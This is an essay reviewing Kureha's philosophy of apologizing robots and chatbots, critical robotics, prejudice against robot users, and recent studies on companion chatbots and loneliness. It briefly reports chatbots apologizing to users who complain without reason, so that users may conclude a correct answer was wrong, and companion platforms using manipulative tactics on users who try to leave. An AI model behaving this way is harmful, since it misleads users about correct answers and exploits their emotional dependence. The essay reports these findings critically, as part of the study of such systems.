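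In some cases nobody behind the robot has done anything seriously wrong. When Erica mishears, the visitor only has to repeat a sentence, so there is little to forgive and the developers don't need to express regret. Kureha compares this to a robot praising itself for a successful conversation. The robot would be taking credit that belongs to its makers, but this would do no more harm than a person giving colleagues the credit for his own work. Sparrow would object that any such illusion is wrong because people have a duty to see the world accurately, but Kureha thinks that duty is excessive.

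His other reason is that people constantly apologize for things that are not their fault. At the 2022 Beijing Olympics, officials disqualified the Japanese ski jumper Sara Takanashi over her suit, and her public apology started a debate about whether she needed to make one. Japan also has agencies whose staff apologize on behalf of paying clients. Since society mostly tolerates this, Kureha considers it unfair to forbid robots and their makers from doing the same.

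The comparison with Takanashi is weak, because she took on more blame than she deserved, while a company that lets its robot apologize may take on less than it deserves. The apology agencies are a closer parallel but a more dubious practice. The argument from minor harm is better, and it is enough on its own to justify Erica's apology.

### A minor failure and a serious one

Kureha concludes that whether a robot may be made to apologize can only be decided case by case. The main considerations are how seriously the people behind the robot are at fault, how far users really believe the robot is to blame, and how much the apology affects what people do. Cases involving young children need special care, because they may not tell fiction from reality.

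A robot waiter may be made to apologize for taking tea to the wrong table. Its makers have done nothing worse than sell a machine that occasionally makes mistakes, and the guests lose only a minute. Even if some guests blame the robot, nobody loses compensation or an explanation they were owed.

Suppose a manufacturer releases an update without testing it, and a care robot then tells an elderly man to take his heart medicine twice. He ends up in hospital, and the robot says it is sorry and will be more careful. The man may go on relying on it, and his family may not ask who approved the update. The manufacturer's fault is serious and blaming the robot instead could do great harm, so the manufacturer should apologize and the robot should not.

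The test is harder to apply to small failures that form a pattern. A reception robot that keeps mishearing people with a certain accent delays each of them by only a few seconds, but the pattern may show that the company never tested it with such speakers. The robot's apologies may together keep visitors from complaining, even though each one looks harmless. Kureha's first consideration would count against these apologies, but only if somebody examines the failures together.

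### Critical robotics

Kureha's appeal to human practice relies on habits he dislikes. He thinks people should not have to apologize for trifles, and worries that apologizing robots would help preserve the custom. He therefore ends the paper by proposing "critical robotics". Robotics has so far aimed to build useful machines and to understand people by building humanlike ones. Critical robotics would also aim to question socially accepted values and norms.

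Kureha's model is Michio Okada's "weak robot", such as a trash box that finds litter but cannot pick it up, and so gets people nearby to do it. He sees the weak robot as a criticism of a society that values being able to do things alone. He suggests a robot that never apologizes, to question the demand for excessive responses to small mistakes. In the August 2023 talk, he also suggests one that blatantly dodges responsibility, to mock the evasive apologies of public figures.

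Kureha says the robot that never apologizes must show that it can choose its actions, not just lack the function to apologize. It must do this without leading people to trust it too much, and he admits that he does not know how to design it. This requirement is also in tension with his main argument, because the research he cites found that people hold a robot more responsible when it seems to act intentionally and freely. A robot that visibly refuses to apologize might therefore encourage the misattribution he warns against.

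In a December 2023 talk, *構築的技術哲学としてのクリティカル･ロボティクス*, Kureha contrasts critical robotics with other ways for ethicists to work with engineers. Ethicists have often set limits on technology by identifying likely harms before a product reaches the public. René von Schomberg, a theorist of responsible innovation, wants to move from this "ethics of constraint" to one that helps build better technology. Kureha agrees, but objects that responsible innovation still relies on values that society already accepts or that the parties can agree on. He quotes a Japanese government research programme that promises to develop remote-controlled avatars taking account of "socially accepted ideas", and replies that philosophy's job is to question such ideas rather than teach them.

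His best evidence that robots can do this comes from a 2020 experiment on gender. Children aged six to eight watched videos of either a female construction-worker robot or a female secretary robot. Stereotyping decreased in the first group and increased in the second. His work includes no comparable experiment on apologies, though he says he wants to test the effects of critical robots.

In the December talk he also considers the worry that engineers would impose their morals on everyone else. He answers that the aim is to raise questions, and that public workshops could help to choose those questions and guard against misuse. This answer fits the trash box better than it fits the experiment, in which the videos changed the children's attitudes but may not have led them to question anything.

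### Chatbots that apologize

Kureha's paper mentions chatbots as well as robots, and Tay was a chatbot. In the August 2023 talk he also lists ChatGPT, which he says apologizes often, and Amazon's Alexa, which apologizes whenever a user demands it.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, ask a different question, whether a chatbot's apology is an apology at all. They answer that it is not, or is at most a rote one, like a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold. In their view, apologizing is an act that requires beliefs about oneself, which a chatbot does not acquire by repeating other people's use of "I". It also requires a moral agent who can intend to change and can keep up a relationship. They note that many chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, though better memory already weakens this objection. They also argue that a chatbot's later improvement need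 not express a change of heart, and this point does not depend on memory.

They also reject the defence from fiction, but for a different reason from Kureha's. Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions can be useful because the user learns about the world, much as pretending that Orion has a belt can help someone find a star. But a user who pretends that a chatbot apologizes usually learns nothing beyond the pretence. They allow that this would change if a chatbot apologized more profusely for more serious errors and refused to apologize when it had made none.

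The two positions are compatible, since Kureha already assumes that robots cannot apologize by themselves and asks only what people may make them do. Magnus and colleagues also come close to his view on design. They warn that chatbot apologies can mislead users, but accept that the benefits may sometimes outweigh the risk. Their preprint does not cite Kureha, and they repeat in the published version that philosophers have not addressed chatbot apologies, which overlooks his paper.

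His objection also applies to chatbots, because a company can hide behind a chatbot as it can behind a robot. His case-by-case test is harder to transfer. Erica's programmers wrote an apology for one kind of minor failure, whereas a chatbot may use similar words for a typing error and a costly mistake. When Magnus and colleagues told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, it said it was really sorry before asking what the topic had been. Developers cannot review each case in advance, so they would have to train the system to distinguish minor failures from serious ones and to direct people with serious complaints to the company.

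Chatbots also apologize when a user complains without reason. Nobody is at fault then, so there is no blame to misplace, but the user may conclude that a correct answer was wrong. Kureha's test, which is mainly about blame, does not cover this harm. When a chatbot has made a real error, explaining it might help more than expressing regret. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues found that users generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong, but when the error was a biased answer, they favoured apologies that acknowledged its emotional impact.

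Harland and colleagues discuss Kureha in their review, which *Artificial Intelligence Review* published in December 2025. In the preprint, they say he holds that it is impermissible for AI to apologize, but that is the objection he begins with, not his conclusion. They argue against it on the grounds that users can tell a system's errors from its maker's misconduct, and that with advanced AI there may be no human responsible for the offence.

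Whether users can tell the difference is an empirical question, and Kureha's test already allows for the answer. The responsibility gap is a more serious problem for him, because his reply to it relied on Erica's limited autonomy, and newer AI systems can do far more without supervision. But even if no person is to blame for what such a system does, it does not follow that the system is to blame. Harland and colleagues themselves say that a valid admission of responsibility requires an agent that understands and controls its actions. If a system lacks that understanding and control, its apology still misplaces the blame, and the company that released it is still better able to compensate the user and correct the fault.

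## Attachment to robots and prejudice against their users

People who accept a robot's apology or grow fond of a robot treat it as more than a machine. In his 2021 paper on Japan, Kureha discusses three common worries about this fondness as part of his case against praising techno-animism, but he doubts how serious they are. In 2024 he turned to prejudice against people who use robots, a danger he thinks some critics of robots have helped create.

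### Dependence, deception and exploitation

The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues that people are coming to prefer talking to robots because it is less stressful than talking to each other. She thinks this makes them depend on the machines, weakens their relationships, and leaves them lonelier and less capable of empathy. Kureha objects that Turkle relied on interviews, and that in 2021 there was not enough evidence of serious harm. Researchers had also reported benefits, such as therapeutic effects on people with dementia and help with communication for autistic children. He expected a robot's effects to depend on how people introduce it and what they have it do, and he noted wide agreement that robots should not replace human company.

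Robert Sparrow considers it unethical to build robot dogs because they deceive their owners by seeming to feel affection for them. Kureha replies that most owners are not deceived but are playing make-believe. He makes an exception for young children and people with dementia, who may really be deceived and whose dignity he wants parents and carers to protect. He later found the make-believe defence less convincing when the issue was blame rather than affection.

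Affection for a robot dog, unlike affection for a real one, also gives a manufacturer power over the owner. Kureha takes an example from the EPSRC principles, in which a manufacturer invents expensive needs for its robot. He does not answer this worry separately, but he concludes in general that treating robots like animals is mostly harmless and that people can deal with the harmful cases as they arise.

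The point about make-believe does not answer the worry about exploitation, because an owner who knows that the robot dog feels nothing may still pay to keep it going. The problem also goes beyond isolated cases. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, point out that AI companies have strong incentives to maximize how long users stay and how often they return, and that companion platforms use manipulative tactics on users who try to leave.

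### The stereotype of the lonely user

In the 2024 paper, Kureha takes his definitions from social psychology. A stereotype is the image that members of a group share certain traits. It becomes prejudice when a feeling such as contempt or pity accompanies it, and discrimination when people act on it unfairly. Assuming that a woman with a robot is lonely is stereotyping, pitying her for it is prejudice, and avoiding her is discrimination.

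The stereotype takes two forms. Some people believe users turn to robots because they are lonely, and others believe robots make users lonely or isolated. Kureha considers this stereotype one of the most urgent problems in robot ethics and, at the present level of technology, a more realistic one than robot rights or consciousness.

He illustrates it with *Time of Eve*, a Japanese anime released online in 2008 and 2009 and in cinemas in 2010. Much of it is set in a café where customers must not distinguish between humans and robots. Outside the café, people sneer at young people who treat androids as human, calling them *dori-kei*, short for a supposed condition called "Android Holic". In television interviews, passers-by find them disgusting and guess that they are lonely and have no friends. An "ethics committee" campaigns against the spread of robots. Kureha draws attention to the medical-sounding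 name. Viewers never learn whether the condition exists, so it may be pseudoscience, but the name still marks the users as sick.

He sees the same pattern in older prejudices. The word *otaku*, for devoted fans of games and anime, caught on in the late 1980s, and many people pictured these fans as lacking social skills, unable to tell fiction from reality, and people who might commit crimes. The philosopher Andy Clark described a similar caricature of internet users as lonely youths at a keyboard. "Smartphone addiction" is not an official diagnosis, but the term is common in Japan, and in 2020 Kagawa Prefecture adopted an ordinance against addiction to games and the internet.

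Some people deny being lonely when others assume they are. Akihiko Kondo, who has publicly declared his marriage to the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, told a research group that he had never felt lonely. He had been falling in love with fictional characters since childhood and did not see them as substitutes for people.

Kureha is most concerned about academic writing. Okada, whose weak robots Kureha admires, co-edited a 2014 book with Matsumoto. It opens with an old woman in a park, looking at cherry blossom and talking to the soft-toy robot she is holding. The writer finds the sight painful and sees her as a symbol of a society without ties, but admits that it is rude to speculate. Kureha answers that she might be a former engineer who now runs an IT company and knows exactly what the robot is and how she looks to passers-by. Robot ethicists often cite the episode, but the writer's interpretation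 of it is guesswork.

In 2022 the engineer Tomiyama made a similar assumption in a defence of care robots. He cited a *New Yorker* article in which an 85-year-old man amuses himself by teasing a robot dog, and wrote that this was undoubtedly easing the man's loneliness. In the article, the man calls the dog just right for someone who has nobody else, but the reporter never directly writes that he felt lonely. Kureha thinks Okada and Tomiyama were repeating a common belief, and he does not accuse them of being especially prejudiced. But he thinks researchers can strengthen the belief by repeating it.

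### Loneliness among older people

Both examples involve older people, and Kureha thinks the stereotype of robot users comes partly from an existing stereotype of old age. Companies present companion robots as a remedy for loneliness in later life. Critics such as Sparrow and Turkle ask whether the remedy is acceptable, and writers on both sides often assume that older people are lonely.

The evidence does not support them. In some surveys, loneliness is highest among the young and the old, and in others it is highest among the young and lowest among the old. Kureha gives most weight to a 2021 meta-analysis by Chawla and colleagues, who concluded that about one older person in four experiences loneliness, that severe and lasting loneliness is rare, and that it does not increase with age. In a Japanese government survey of 2022, people in their twenties and thirties were the most likely to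 feel lonely often or always, and people over sixty were less likely than other age groups to feel this way. Berridge and colleagues found in 2023 that nearly 70 per cent of older people did not expect a robot to make them less lonely.

Kureha also warns against confusing loneliness with isolation. Loneliness is a painful feeling about lacking relationships, while isolation is a lack of relationships that makes life difficult. Older people make up a large share of those who die alone in Japan, which is a good reason to worry about their isolation, but many isolated people do not feel lonely.

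These findings undermine the assumption that a typical older person is lonely, but they are not about robot users. People who buy companion robots could be lonelier than others their age, even if the age group as a whole is not lonely. Kureha partly anticipates this objection, writing that even if lonely people do tend to like robots, that would not justify seeing any particular user as lonely. This argument is the strongest part of his case because it does not depend on any survey.

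Kureha's claim that prejudice against robot users is spreading has less support. He relies on an anime, a few publications and the history of other media, and cites no survey of what the public thinks of these users, even though he advocates evidence-based robot ethics.

According to Kureha, other people may pity or avoid users of social robots, or treat them as patients. He also thinks the stereotype of older people as lonely adds to prejudice against old people in general and can mislead policy. If developers and officials accept it, they may put robots into care homes for residents who never wanted them, especially residents who cannot give consent.

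### Alarm over new media

The belief that robots make people lonely repeats Turkle's worry. Kureha allows that it may be true of some uses, but repeats his 2021 warning that the public may accept it without evidence. The psychologist Akira Sakamoto predicted in 2000 that conversational robots would cause the same alarm as video games. Popular books in Japan have since put forward the "game brain", the "smartphone brain" and the "online brain", and Kureha expects somebody to propose a "robot brain".

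Kureha finds technological determinism in many such warnings, in the sense of a mistaken assumption that a technology has the same effect on society whatever customs and institutions surround it. People who believe this have no reason to look for better ways of using the technology. The sociologist danah boyd argued that most teenagers used social media to reach their friends, and that if they were addicted to anything, it was to each other. Robots can also bring people together. When researchers introduced the robot seal Paro into a care home, the residents interacted more with one another.

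Exaggeration also makes real problems harder to identify. The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over their gaming and it disrupts their daily life, usually for at least a year. According to Kureha, people in Japan confuse this disorder with the pseudoscientific idea of "game brain".

Kureha's recommendations are mostly about how researchers should argue. Roboticists should study possible harms themselves, develop beneficial uses and explain the evidence to the public. Ethicists who raise a concern should base it on how people actually use robots and what each use does to them, or say that the evidence is missing. Anyone who proposes companion robots for older people in particular should explain why, without appealing to the stereotype, and find out whether those people want them. Kureha also welcomes claims of harm that rest on evidence,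 so newer research is a fair test of his position.

### Studies of companions and loneliness

Most of the newer research concerns chatbots, not robots. The best evidence that lonely people seek out artificial companions comes from Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Those who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company, so the stereotype is partly true as a general tendency. But Shi and colleagues cite a representative American survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Although lonely people were overrepresented, the practice was common across the population. Shi and colleagues argue that many users start with a practical task, such as drafting a tense email, and only later begin to confide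 in the chatbot.

Whether using a companion makes people lonely is a separate question. Folk and Dunn found that increased use predicted more emotional isolation, which they measured with a single question. They found no significant effect on a broader measure of social connection, and they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intensive or intimate use had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. But the estimated effects were small, and nearly two-thirds of the sample had dropped out. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because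 they were already seeing other people less.

Randomized trials avoid this last problem, because the researchers decide who uses the companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. After three weeks, the 155 who finished showed no significant difference in loneliness or social health. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another trial, by Li and colleagues, in which students' loneliness fell most when they talked to another student, while a supportive chatbot did no better than writing a journal. Three weeks may be too short to detect a harm that takes months to develop, and people who choose a companion may use it differently from people who are assigned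 one.

A study that Shi and colleagues describe gives Turkle more support. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The preference for talking to a human about personal matters fell by 10.3 per cent among those who discussed such matters with ChatGPT, but hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. The study measured stated preferences rather than behaviour. The difference between the groups also fits Kureha's view that the effects depend on use.

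The trial with a physical robot had a more favourable result. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited 73 people aged 65 or over in the Tokyo area who lived alone and felt lonely. About half of them received a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks. Their loneliness fell by 3.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 0.6 points in the control group. But human operators wrote the robot's conversational replies, and relatives could send messages through it, so the benefit may have come from contact with people. Because the trial included only lonely people, it cannot show how lonely robot users usually are.

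It is also unclear who benefits. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found larger falls in loneliness among participants who had previously had little contact with others, but it had no control group. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. These results need not conflict, since a robot with a human operator is very different from a chatbot.

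Evidence on robots without an operator is still scarce. A Japanese project has surveyed 336 owners of the home robot NICOBO about loneliness, dependence and other topics, and has begun a six-month experiment. Its report for fiscal 2024, Inatani's *「共棲ロボット」との親密な関係形成におけるELSIに関する越境型文理融合研究*, does not yet include results on loneliness.

Kureha's reply to Turkle was fair in 2021, but it is no longer enough, at least for chatbots. Two longitudinal studies now point to a modest harm, though neither proves it. Loneliness also seems to be a more common reason for using a companion than his evidence about older people suggests. His objection to judging individuals still holds, because average effects this small reveal almost nothing about a particular user, and nothing in this research justifies treating users as ill.

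### Face-to-face contact and the pandemic

If robot companions do harm by taking time away from meetings in person, it matters what makes those meetings valuable. In his June 2022 talk on love and other relationships during the pandemic, Kureha disputed the common belief that online communication is worse than meeting face to face because it doesn't involve the body. He called this belief the "face-to-face myth".

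One of Kureha's examples is research by Robert Kraut, who is also an author of the Character.AI study. In 1998, Kraut and colleagues reported that people who began using the internet talked less with their families, had smaller social circles and became lonelier. When they followed up the same people, these links had disappeared, and in a new sample internet users' social circles tended to grow. Kureha suggests this was partly because more people had come online. The internet became more sociable as people's friends joined it, which gives little reassurance about companion chatbots, because they have nobody at the other end however many people use them.

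He also cites a 2018 review in which Adam Waytz and Kurt Gray concluded that online contact makes people more sociable when it supplements close in-person relationships or when such relationships are unavailable, but less sociable when it replaces close relationships with shallow exchanges.

Kureha's own theory starts from a case in Fremont, California. In 2019, a hospital doctor told a patient over a video robot that he did not have long to live, and the family was outraged. *The New York Times* suggested that such devices convey nuance poorly and do not allow touch. Kureha thinks a better device would not have helped, because the choice of medium itself sends what he calls a "meta-message" about how to take the words. The family needed to see that the doctor was putting their feelings before his own convenience. A visit in person can show commitment because it is inefficient, but by choosing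 the robot, the doctor conveyed that he cared about efficiency.

The same choice can mean different things, depending on the alternatives, the purpose of the conversation, the relationship and local custom. In Ken Liu's story "Presence", a son in America uses a remote-controlled robot to care for his sick mother overseas, and feels guilty. Kureha suggests this is because he could travel to her but does not. If he could not travel, the robot might not seem a poor substitute.

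Meeting in person isn't better for everyone, either. A deaf person who lip-reads may follow a video call more easily than a conversation with people in masks, and some people find eye contact difficult. Kureha suspects that those who dislike video meetings include people of high status, who can no longer use seating, posture and tone of voice to dominate others. He thinks all human communication, including speech, is artificial, so people can redesign it.

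The talk is about machines that connect people, so it does not show that a relationship with a robot is as good as one with a person. But Kureha's theory could also apply to companion robots. Suppose one daughter gives her father a robot because she lives abroad and cannot visit often, and another gives her father an identical robot to avoid visiting. The second father has reason to feel hurt.
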